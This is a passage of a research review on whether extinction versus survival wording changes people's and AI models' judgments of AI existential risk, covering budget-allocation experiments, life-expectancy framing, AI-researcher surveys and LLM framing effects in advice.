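As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have told one group that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, told another that it has a 90 percent chance of not causing it, and compared their reactions. In the closest study, people divided money among several extinction risks, and the researchers reported no framing effect, although some of their figures suggest that the wording made a difference. Wording clearly matters when people choose between a certain loss of billions of lives and a gamble with all of them.

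### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine running an organization that works to prevent human extinction. Participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent disasters. For each disaster, they read how likely it was and how much spending the whole budget on it would change that probability. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120.

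The goal was to maximize the chance that none of the three disasters happened. When disasters are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each. Suppose humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another, which gives it a 1.6 percent chance of surviving both. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6 percent (9% × 40%). Raising the 40 percent to 80 percent increases it only to 3.2 percent (4% × 80%). The 5-point improvement helps more because it more than doubles one factor, while the 40-point improvement exactly doubles the other.

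Elga and colleagues proved that the best way to divide the money depends on a single ratio for each risk: the current chance of survival divided by the number of points the whole budget would add to it. If *k* is the number of risks worth funding, each of them should receive this share of the budget:

- share = 1/*k* + (average ratio of the funded risks − this risk's ratio)

In the example, the ratios are 4/5 = 0.8 and 40/40 = 1, and their average is 0.9. If the whole budget could buy either improvement, the first catastrophe should get 60 percent of the money and the second 40 percent. Humanity's chances of surviving them would rise to 7 and 56 percent, which gives a 3.9 percent chance of surviving both.

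In the first experiment, in November 2023, participants read the chance that each disaster would happen and how much the money would reduce it. In January 2024, two new groups read the chance of *avoiding* each disaster and how much the money would raise it. One of these groups also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that chance, such as 2.25 for a rise from 4 to 9 percent. The analysis covers 2,072 people, with 783 in the first experiment, 797 in the plain survival version and 492 in the version with the multiplying factor.

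The survival frame could have improved people's answers, regardless of fear or comfort, because it shows the numbers that have to be multiplied. Someone who instead reads that the disasters have a 96 percent and a 60 percent chance of happening must first subtract each number from 100.

### What participants did with the money

Participants correctly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They made the same mistakes in all three versions. Average allocations in the extinction frame correlated at 0.83 with those in the plain survival version and at 0.90 with those in the version with the multiplying factor. Elga and colleagues detected no framing effect and concluded that the wording had done little to improve people's answers.

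One of the tests behind this conclusion could not have detected an effect. Each person's three allocations add up to the whole budget, so the average allocation is a third of the budget in every group, whatever people choose. Comparing the averages therefore always gives t = 0.00 and p = 1.00, the result that Elga and colleagues report. They also ran a regression designed for shares with a fixed total, which found no significant effect (p = 0.65). They did not test specifically whether the frame changed how strongly people responded to the deadliness of a risk.

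Spending allocations in the two survival versions had a correlation of 0.85, so changing the frame altered the pattern of spending no more than adding a multiplying factor did. However, two groups' allocations can be highly correlated even if one group favors the deadliest risks much more strongly.

The researchers measured how strongly people favored those risks by fitting a simple model to each group's choices. The model has one weight for the current chance of survival and another for how much the money would help. A higher weight means people responded more to that number. The last column shows how closely each group's average allocations matched the best ones.

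| Version | Weight on current chance of survival | Weight on how much money helps | Correlation with best allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0.97 | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 0.34 | 2.94 | 0.52 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster, with multiplying factor | 0.40 | 3.31 | 0.52 |
| Best allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 | |

The weight on the current chance of survival was only about a third as large in the plain survival version as in the extinction frame. An invented problem shows what this means in dollars. Suppose humanity has a 10, 30 and 60 percent chance of surviving three disasters, and the whole budget would add 30 points to any one of them. The table gives the spending that the fitted weights imply, along with the best possible spending:

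| Chance of surviving the disaster | Extinction frame | Plain survival version | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $41 million | $36 million | $83 million |
| 30% | $34 million | $34 million | $17 million |
| 60% | $25 million | $30 million | $0 |

The survival frame shifts about $5 million from the deadliest risk to the least deadly one. This shift is small compared with how far both groups are from the best answer, but its direction is what one would expect if survival wording makes a danger seem less urgent.

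The drop from 0.74 to 0.52 in the last column of the earlier table also suggests a difference between the groups. Random variation in the answers is unlikely to explain it, because each problem received about 40 answers in both the extinction frame and the plain survival version, and the simple model fitted the survival answers better (a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.84 for the extinction answers).

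### Why the study leaves the question open

Elga and colleagues give no margin of error for the weights, and something other than the frame could have caused the difference. They recruited the groups two months apart instead of assigning people to a frame at random. The survival versions also gave an extra number for each disaster, the chance of avoiding it if the whole budget were spent on preventing it. Someone who preferred a final figure of 80 percent to one of 9 percent would have favored the less deadly risk, and might have done the same in the extinction frame if it had included the extra numbers.

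Many participants also failed a check that they were following the task: 35 percent in the first experiment, 34 percent in the plain survival version and 59 percent in the version with the multiplying factor. Inattentive participants can hide a framing effect, a problem that *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (2026) raises about an experiment on whether to allow a Ku Klux Klan rally. Elga and colleagues analyzed only the people who passed, which is reasonable when failure rates are nearly equal, as in the first two groups. But the 41 percent who passed in the third group were probably better with numbers than those who passed in the other two, which makes the comparison less reliable.

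A larger limitation is that dividing a fixed budget doesn't show how worried people are. If the extinction frame had doubled their alarm about all three disasters, they might still have divided the $100 million the same way. Someone who hears a p(doom) has to decide how much to worry and what to give up for precautions, and the experiment measured neither.

The risks in the experiment were also much higher than most estimates of p(doom). In the paper's sample problem, the three disasters had 98, 91 and 57 percent chances of happening, leaving humanity less than one chance in a thousand of avoiding them all. At such high risks, the survival frame sounds about as bad as the mortality frame: "a 2 percent chance of avoiding the disaster" is little more comforting than "a 98 percent chance of disaster". But when the risk is 10 percent, the survival frame gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster,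 which sounds reassuring. Framing could therefore have no effect in these problems and still have one in ordinary statements about AI.

The lesson about multiplying probabilities also matters less when the risks are small. Elga agreed in an online discussion of the paper and gave an example with survival probabilities of 90 and 99 percent. Adding a percentage point to the 90 improves the overall chance of survival by only 10 percent more than adding one to the 99. When comparing two risks of that size, choosing the larger reduction will usually give the right answer.

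### Gambling with six billion lives

The disease problem, which offers a choice between a sure option and a gamble, produces a large framing effect even when the number of lives at risk is close to the population of the world. *A re-examination of the effect of contextual group size on people's attitude* (Shimizu and Udagawa, 2011) reports a 2001 experiment by X. T. Wang and colleagues in which 6 billion lives were at stake. The gamble was chosen by 36 percent of participants when the outcomes were described as lives saved and by 66 percent when they were described as deaths. There were only 50 people in each group, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 49 percentage points.

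If the gamble fails, all 6 billion people at risk die, which in 2001 would have come close to human extinction. Most people who read the options described in terms of deaths still preferred the gamble to the certain loss of 4 billion lives.

Wang proposes that wording has the most influence when the people at risk are a large, anonymous crowd, because people think of a small group as family or friends and pay less attention to the frame. In the 2001 experiment, 70 percent chose the gamble in both frames when six lives were at risk. If Wang is right, responses to extinction risk should be especially sensitive to wording. But among 1,893 people in Japan, Shimizu and Udagawa found a framing effect of between 13 and 20 points for every group size from 6 to 60,000. Their results give no reason to expect the effect to grow or disappear when the risk is extinction.

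The original problem, with 600 lives, still produces a clear effect in large samples. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) gave it to more than 2,000 people, who rated their preference on a six-point scale from the sure option to the gamble. The average was 2.85 when the outcomes were lives saved and 3.84 when they were deaths, and a later round of the survey gave similar results. So the lack of a detected effect in the budget study probably does not mean that wording no longer influences survey respondents. These results apply to AI most directly when someone presents a policy decision as a gamble.

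### How bad people think extinction is

Choosing the gamble makes more sense if the death of everyone seems only somewhat worse than the death of 4 billion people. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, found that many people see extinction this way. They asked people in Britain to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Many philosophers and other academics who work on preventing extinction think the step from 80 to 100 percent is worse than the step from 0 to 80, because the survivors of a smaller catastrophe could rebuild. Only 23 percent of the participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order agreed.

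The proportion rose to 50 percent when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when the description said that survivors would have a very long and much better future. When the researchers repeated the study with Americans, the three figures were 19, 39 and 67 percent.

The longer descriptions contain more information, so these are not strictly framing effects. But the reminder about long-term consequences added little that people could not have worked out themselves, since they already know that humanity cannot recover from extinction. Their judgments seem to depend heavily on what they are thinking about at the time. In a blog post on the research, Schubert (2019) suggested that small changes in presentation may have unusually large effects on answers to questions about extinction, because the questions are difficult and most people have not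 thought much about them.

The survival frame could therefore make people *more* concerned. "Humanity survives" might remind them of the long future that extinction would prevent, while "extinction" might make them think only of the deaths. Neither Schubert and colleagues nor Elga and colleagues tested this.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Giving people reasons did little to change how they ranked preventing extinction against other social problems. Framing doesn't depend on giving reasons, so it might still have an effect, but this result makes a large, lasting change in priorities less likely.

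### Probabilities in other kinds of warning

A single probability of a bad outcome, with no treatment or gamble to choose, is closer to a p(doom). *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes an experiment of this kind by Freeman and colleagues on COVID-19. Some participants read that 2 percent of people with a given result would be expected to die if they caught the disease, and others read that 98 percent would be expected to survive. Those who read about deaths found the information more uncertain. If the same happens with AI, the extinction frame could make a forecast sound both more frightening and less reliable, which would have opposite effects on listeners.

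In an experiment, wording could change many people's minds without changing the average response, if some came to think the risk was higher and others thought it was lower. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes mixed reactions like these in focus groups run for the agency. One statement gave an 80 percent chance that the most exposed consumers were within the safe level of a substance, and it left people's views of the risk roughly unchanged. The other gave a 20 percent chance that they exceeded the safe level. It made people reconsider, but some then thought the risk was higher and others thought it was lower. The agency warns that the sample was small. The positive statement also began by referring to what the scientists knew, while the negative one began with the uncertainties, so the framing of the probability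 was not the only difference between them.

The closest evidence on action comes from climate change. *The future that may (or may not) come* (Morton, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2011) varied both how uncertain a climate forecast was and whether it stressed the possible losses or the possibility that they would not happen. According to a summary by TABLE (2011), a website on food and the environment, greater uncertainty made people less willing to change their behavior when the forecast stressed the losses, but more willing when it stressed that the losses might be avoided. In the second of the two studies, this difference depended on whether people felt their actions could achieve anything.

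This runs against the assumption that the most alarming wording is the best way to get people to act. A highly uncertain forecast of extinction might leave listeners feeling helpless, while the same forecast stated as a chance of survival might suggest there is something to save. The evidence for this is weak, however. The studies had 88 and 120 participants, or only about 22 and 30 for each combination of frame and uncertainty. They measured what people intended to do. People can recycle or drive less on their own, but few can do much about AI by themselves. The result is a good reason to measure concern and willingness to act separately.

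Wording can also change how well supported a forecast seems. *How subtle word choices can undermine a scientific climate message* reports that people see less scientific evidence and agreement behind a climate projection that calls an outcome "unlikely" than behind one that uses an equivalent positive phrase. The experiment compared verbal phrases, so it does not show whether switching between complementary numbers, such as 10 and 90 percent, would have the same effect.

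### The missing experiment

Existing experiments on AI warnings have changed the subject of the warning, as when Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared messages about extinction with messages about jobs and children. To test the frame, researchers would have to keep the subject, the date and the probability the same and change only the wording. Each participant would read one of four versions, chosen at random:

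| Version | Statement for a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|
| Extinction frame | There is a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction this century. |
| Exact complement | There is a 90 percent chance that AI does not cause human extinction this century. |
| Positive wording | There is a 90 percent chance that humanity survives the development of AI this century. |
| Both numbers | The first two statements together, in random order |

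The main comparison would be between the extinction frame and its exact complement. The positive wording would show whether removing the word "extinction" makes people feel safer. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) used a similar design for predictions of success, with positive, negative and combined versions. It left out phrases such as "not a failure" because earlier research suggested that they make little difference to attribute framing. That may not hold for "extinction", a much more frightening word than "failure".

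The experiment should use several probabilities, since the effect may depend on the size of the risk. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* provides two useful levels. Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century was 5 percent, and people said the risk would have to be around 30 percent to become the very highest priority. Adding 10 percent would show whether doubling a small risk increases concern, which prospect theory predicts and the gist account does not. A very high level, such as 90 percent, would allow a comparison with the budget study.

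Participants should then say how concerned they are and whether they support a specific policy with a stated drawback, such as a delay in new AI medicines. At the end, they should write down the probability they had read. This would let researchers identify people who remember a 90 percent chance of survival as a 90 percent chance of extinction, since their concern would come from a misreading.

The policy question needs careful wording. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a Harvard book talk whether reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. This question is convenient because earlier polls used it too, but it would show the word "extinction" to people who had just read the positive wording, which would weaken the contrast. A question about "the risks of advanced AI" would avoid this. Recruitment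 also matters, because 93 percent of the book talk audience agreed before the talk began, which left almost no room for an increase. In a 2023 national poll, 70 percent agreed.

Researchers should check participants' attention before showing them the forecast. If they check afterward and one version is harder to understand, they will exclude more of the people who read that version, as happened with the multiplying factor, and the groups will no longer be comparable.

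The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The table shows how many people each group needs for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5 percent level:

| Support for the policy in the two frames | Framing effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 82% and 56%, as for surgery in 1982 | 26 points | 46 |
| 50% and 40% | 10 points | 385 |
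| 50% and 45% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 2 points | 9,800 |

Five points is a sensible target because a shift that large could decide a close vote. If a study with 1,560 people per group found no difference at all, it would rule out an effect of more than about 3.5 points in either direction. The budget study sets no such limit on how much the frame could change concern or support for a policy.

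With four versions, the experiment would need 6,240 people to measure the average effect across all the probability levels. Measuring a 5-point effect separately at 5, 10 and 30 percent would take three times as many. Detecting a 5-point difference between the effects at two levels would take about 3,140 people for each combination of wording and probability. At the $12 an hour that Elga and colleagues paid their participants, a two-minute questionnaire for 6,240 people would cost about $2,500 before fees, so cost is unlikely to be why nobody has run the experiment.

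## Do people give different estimates when asked about survival?

People asked for their chance of living to a certain age expect to live seven to nine years longer than people asked for their chance of dying by it. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for extinction caused by AI, and the best-known survey of AI researchers asks only for the chance of the bad outcome. If wording affects those answers too, framing has already influenced a p(doom) before any journalist restates it.

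### Living to 85 or dying by 85

Payne, Sagara and colleagues (2013), in *Life Expectancy as a Constructed Belief*, asked some people for the chance that they would live to a given age and others for the chance that they would die by that age. Across three studies with 2,300 respondents, the average life expectancy implied by people's answers was 7.38 to 9.17 years longer when the question was about living.

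The researchers estimated each person's life expectancy by asking for percentages at several ages, fitting a curve to the answers and finding the age at which the chance of being dead was 50%. The averages were about 76 in the live-to frame and 67 in the die-by frame. In the United States, 67 is the normal retirement age for people born after 1960, so the average in the die-by frame implied almost no need for retirement savings. Later surveys of 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and Australia found the same effect.

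Payne and colleagues propose that people construct a life expectancy when asked, rather than recalling one from memory, and that the question influences what they think of. To test this, the researchers had people list their thoughts while estimating their chance of living to 85 or of dying by then, and later label each thought as being about life, death or neither. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Life Expectancy Predictions*, people asked about living to 85 had more thoughts about living and fewer about dying than people asked about dying by then. They also had more positive thoughts about being alive at 85, which seemed to raise their estimates. This fits the proposal but doesn't prove it, because people who had already settled on a high estimate might have listed positive thoughts to match.

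People probably construct a p(doom) in much the same way. A question about extinction might make them think of engineered viruses or machines that resist being shut down, while one about avoiding extinction might make them think of safety research or predicted disasters that never happened. The extinction question should then produce higher estimates of the risk. The extinction frame also usually sounds more alarming to listeners, so the public could hear a higher number in a more frightening form.

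### When people name an age

The direction of the effect can change with the kind of answer people have to give. Comerford and Robinson (2017), in *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life*, suspected that asking for percentages contributed to the effect. They randomly assigned people in the United Kingdom to the live-to or die-by frame, and to giving either percentages for four ages or a single age. The analysis covers 417 people. The die-by frame lowered estimates of life expectancy by six to seven years when people gave percentages, much as before, but raised them by three years when people gave a single age.

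A second study used only the single-age questions, in a representative sample of British adults. The average age given was 83.5 in the die-by frame and 81.7 in the live-to frame, so the reversal appeared again but was smaller.

Comerford and Robinson cannot explain the reversal, but they mention one possibility. People asked what age they will "live to" may include only ages they feel fairly sure of reaching, while people asked what age they will "die by" may exclude only ages that seem out of reach. Doubtful ages in between would then count only in the die-by frame. The word "by" might also be responsible. Someone who promises to finish a job by Friday usually leaves a margin, and someone naming an age they will die by may do the same. If so, the two single-age questions differ slightly in meaning.

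Of the 220 people who gave percentages, 28 implied that they were more likely to be alive at an older age than at a younger one, which is impossible. Twenty-four of the 28 were in the die-by frame. Their stated chances of having died should have risen with age but fell between at least two of the ages, as they would if people had answered with their chances of living. The researchers could find and exclude these people because they had asked about four ages, but a survey with a single question about extinction can't check for this inconsistency.

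Rounding also differed between the frames. In the live-to frame, 18 people under 65 said they were 100 percent certain to reach 65, but only 3 in the die-by frame gave themselves a 0 percent chance of dying by then. Such rounding could matter a good deal for small risks. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2 percent chance might say "2 percent" when asked about extinction but round up to "100 percent" when asked about avoiding it.

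People usually give p(doom) as a percentage, so the first result is the better guide to it. But the reversal suggests that asking about death may not always produce the gloomier answer.

### Do the two answers add up to 100?

Researchers can look for a framing effect in estimates of extinction without knowing the true risk. They would ask one random group for the chance that AI causes human extinction and another for the chance that it does not. Because the groups are random, the two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Any departure from 100 is the framing effect in percentage points:

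- framing effect = average chance of extinction + average chance of avoiding it − 100

Psychologists call this a test of coherence because it checks whether probabilities are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. Comerford and Robinson cite experiments by Yamagishi (2002) and Mandel (2005), the latter on terrorist attacks, as evidence that an outcome seems more likely when the question focuses on it. If estimates of extinction follow this pattern, the two averages will add up to more than 100%.

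The total needs careful interpretation. In the invented cases below, everyone really thinks that the risk of extinction is 10 percent:

| What respondents do | Average chance of extinction | Average chance of avoiding it | Total | Risk implied by the second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report their opinion accurately | 10% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
| Add 5 points to whatever they are estimating | 15% | 95% | 110% | 5% |
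| One in ten misreads the second question and says "10%" | 10% | 82% | 92% | 18% |
| One in seven says "50%" to mean "no idea" | 15.7% | 84.3% | 100% | 15.7% |

The second row adapts an example from Comerford and Robinson. A bias of 5 points makes the risk look three times as high in one frame as in the other, because 5 points is half of the 10 percent risk. For a risk near 50 percent, the same bias would hardly matter.

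In the third row, a few misreadings bring the total well below 100, although nobody's opinion depends on the frame. Using medians would solve this because the middle answer to the second question is still 90 percent. The medians from the two groups should also add up to 100.

The last row passes the test even though both averages exaggerate the risk, and this is a realistic problem. In the 2006 round of a large American survey of older adults, 23 percent of those who estimated their chance of living to 75 said "50 percent". When asked a follow-up question, only 37 percent of that group said they thought the two outcomes were equally likely. About one in seven of those who gave an estimate had therefore said 50 percent without believing that the outcomes were equally likely.

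How researchers combine the answers also matters. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root, because a few high estimates affect it less than they affect an ordinary average. If two people put the risk of extinction at 1 and 25 percent, the geometric mean is 5 percent. Their chances of avoiding extinction, 99 and 75 percent, have a geometric mean of about 86 percent. The two means add up to 91 percent instead of 100, and a researcher could mistake this gap for a framing effect when it comes from the averaging method. Taking the geometric mean of the odds avoids the problem, because reversing the question inverts each person's odds and therefore inverts the mean.

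### How researchers word the question for AI experts

The most widely used estimates from AI researchers come from a survey in the fall of 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

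| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

None of the three questions asks for the chance of avoiding the outcome, so nobody can check whether estimates of the outcome and of avoiding it would add up to 100%. But the answers are inconsistent in a related way. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the average estimate was 3.2 percentage points higher among the researchers who read about losing control. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100.

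Naming a specific danger may have made extinction easier to imagine, much as the live-to question seems to have made people think about being alive. Alternatively, some researchers may have taken the question to assume that people *will* lose control, in which case a higher probability would be reasonable.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). This is the closest the survey comes to asking about both survival and extinction. The average for extremely bad outcomes was 9 percent, well below the average for each of the three extinction questions.

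The mean estimate was lower for "extremely bad" outcomes than for extinction, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist. This is probably because respondents also had to assign some probability to good outcomes. Question order could also have contributed, since respondents reached the extinction question at the end of the survey. The median was 5 percent, the same as for two of the three extinction questions, so the difference comes mostly from people who gave high estimates.

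AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, treats the 5 percent median as robust because it hardly changes with the wording. That is fair for the wordings tested, but three of the questions ask about extinction and the fourth uses it as an example, so their agreement does not show how researchers would answer a question about survival.

On another subject, the same researchers' forecasts differed greatly depending on whether they were asked for a probability or a date, as with life expectancy. Some gave the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within 10, 20 and 50 years. Others gave the number of years until that probability reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. The combined forecast reached 50 percent at 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second.

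A survival version of the extinction question would be easy to add but awkward to word. The existing questions also count permanent disempowerment, so "What is the chance that humanity survives?" is not their exact opposite. A researcher who gives 10 percent to extinction and 10 percent to disempowerment without extinction would answer 20 percent to an existing question and 90 percent to the survival question, for a total of 110, even though the wording had no effect. An accurate version would have to ask for the chance that AI causes neither outcome. If 655 researchers had answered it, as many as answered the 100-year question, comparing the two groups would probably have revealed any difference of 4 points or more.

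The 2023 results are now three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she said the results were still to come. Kauk put the first of the three questions to AI models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), and still used the 2023 answers as the human comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) has more recent expert forecasts of when AI will reach particular capabilities.

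Kestin and Soares adapted the first question for their audience at Harvard. The audience's median answer before the talk was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers. This difference does not measure how much wording matters, because the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, more than two years of AI progress separated the surveys, and the Harvard version offered ranges instead of a blank space and added the word "unimpeded".

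### Percentages and "1 in X"

A much larger difference appeared when researchers changed how people wrote down their estimates. From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) took part in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament on threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

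The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians were:

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
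| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Both versions ask about extinction, so the result doesn't compare survival and extinction frames, but it does show that some people's answers depend little on a fixed belief. If the low answers are right, the percentages overstate the danger by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The follow-up differed in both its answer format and its examples. The new format makes tiny probabilities easy to express, because people only have to write a large number. To give the first "1 in X" median as a percentage, they would have to write 0.0000067, and many people probably think of a percentage as a whole number between 0 and 100. The examples may also have affected the answers. They included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Someone who considers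 extinction very unlikely might find the rarest events on the list and choose a similar number.

Separating the format from the examples would take four groups, and the institute tested only two of the combinations:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | not tested |
| "1 in X" | not tested | 1 in 15 million |

If people still said about 5 percent after learning that the risk of dying from lightning is 0.0003 percent, the examples alone could not explain the drop. If people using "1 in X" without examples gave answers near 1 in 20, the format alone could not explain it. Both could matter. A fifth group given more common examples, such as rolling a particular number on a die, would show whether the rarity of the examples lowers the estimates.

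The graduates also answered a question that required no probability at all. According to Bridget Williams, who summarized these results with the institute, their median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. The experts' median was 6261 and the superforecasters' was 15,000. If each year is treated as the point where extinction has even odds, and the risk is the same every year, these dates imply the following risks:

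| Group | Median year of extinction | Risk by 2100 implied by that year | Risk by 2100 given as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 2500 | 11% | 5% |
| Experts | 6261 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' answers could be consistent, since many people think this century is unusually dangerous. The graduates' date fits their 5 percent estimate much better than their 1 in 15 million estimate. At a constant rate, the lower estimate would mean that the chance of extinction reaches 50 percent only after about 800 million years. But the date may be no more reliable than the other answers. One reader of the summary suggested that people had just imagined an extinction scenario and guessed when it would happen.

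Grace doubts that the "1 in X" result undermines the researchers' 5 percent estimate. She argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001 percent but who feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave answers of 10 percent or more, which are hard to explain as clumsy attempts to express a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest, although they had presumably come across other rare events by then.

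The graduates' median was also 5 percent and still fell sharply, which weakens her first argument. Her last argument is stronger, because people with settled opinions should be less affected by the format, and AI researchers are more used to numbers than most graduates. Testing this on researchers directly would still be better.

As of October 2025, Grace knew of no other study that had found such a large effect. The institute planned further work. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero until asked about them, and then overestimate them. Merely asking for a p(doom) might therefore raise it, whichever outcome the question names.

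Past accuracy is little help in choosing between the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later check on the tournament, found no correlation between how well people predicted short-run events and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Morris describes two other tests: whether forecasters contradict themselves when they compare very small risks, and whether they give accurate probabilities in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the right answer.

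## Are AI models that explain risks swayed by the same wording?

Most AI models that researchers have tested give different advice when the same probability is worded differently. In the broadest test, seven models changed their recommendation in about a third of cases when researchers restated a chance of success as the equivalent chance of failure. Stating both chances removed most of the difference. These tests did not use a probability of human extinction or include the strongest models available in December 2026.

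When someone asks a chatbot what a risk figure means, the framing of the question may affect the answer, and the answer then frames the risk in its own way for the reader. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *This Treatment Works, Right?* that patients increasingly ask chatbots medical questions. People presumably also ask them about p(doom) figures they have seen in headlines.

### GPT-4 and the lung cancer problem

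Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 play 500 clinicians of varying specialty, experience, gender and place of work. The model recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75 percent of answers in the survival frame and 12 percent in the mortality frame. This 63-point effect is about as large as the one among the Milan students. It is well above the 34 points that earlier research found among physicians, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*.

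The 500 simulated clinicians were all the same model, and their invented characteristics made little difference. The experiment was therefore more like asking one adviser 500 times than surveying 500 advisers. Other models might not be swayed by the wording, since Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no framing effect in the same case.

In another of the ten cases, GPT-4 handled probabilities well, allowing almost perfectly for false positives on a virus test, which doctors often fail to do. Its answers about surgery are therefore unlikely to come from an inability to subtract 10 from 100.

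*Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2025) tested whether a warning reduces bias by adding the sentence "Please keep in mind cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning" to ten medical cases. The answers became 50 percent longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9 percent, so a chatbot can discuss bias at length and still give biased advice. That figure is an average across ten kinds of bias, and the effect on framing in particular may have been larger or smaller.

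### Advice from seven models

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a single probability and its exact complement, which is much closer to a bare p(doom) than a lung cancer case with several figures. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The positive version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the negative version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not.

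Each scenario appeared with success chances of 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5. The researchers sent every version as a separate query, so a model could answer each wording with no memory of the other, which is impossible for a human participant.

| Model | Recommendation changed with the wording | Changed between "yes" and "no" |
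|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.33% | 1.98% |
| GPT-5 | 33.40% | 1.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.56% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.17% | 0.21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.38% | 0.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.81% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.58% | 0.11% |

The overall rate was 32.41 percent, or about 27 percent without GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all of the changes were to or from "uncertain". Of 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the positive version to "no" in the negative one, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". So the person with the startup is unlikely to get opposite advice, but mentioning the chance of failure will often turn a noncommittal answer into advice against investing.

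Zhang and colleagues also measured how often models give different answers to the same question. They rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a more conversational style and put each version to three of the models three times. Answers disagreed in 7 percent of comparisons between identical wordings and 34 percent of comparisons between opposite wordings. The rates for individual models were less stable. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation in 14 percent of these cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32 percent, which reverses their order in the table.

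The negative wording also raised the models' risk ratings, by an average of 0.54 points when the chance of success was 20 percent but only 0.11 points when it was 80 percent. A 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction is above the tested range, and wording affected the ratings least at the top of that range.

Some of the changes may be defensible, since a user's wording can hint at how worried they are. A higher risk rating is harder to defend, because the startup's odds of failing do not depend on how nervous the investor is.

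### Restating both outcomes

The most effective remedy was to rewrite the question before the model saw it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the single figure with a sentence giving both, such as a 60 percent probability that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40 percent probability that it will not. They call this probability canonicalization. They compared it with an instruction that told the model to work out both probabilities itself and to ignore whether the wording was positive or negative:

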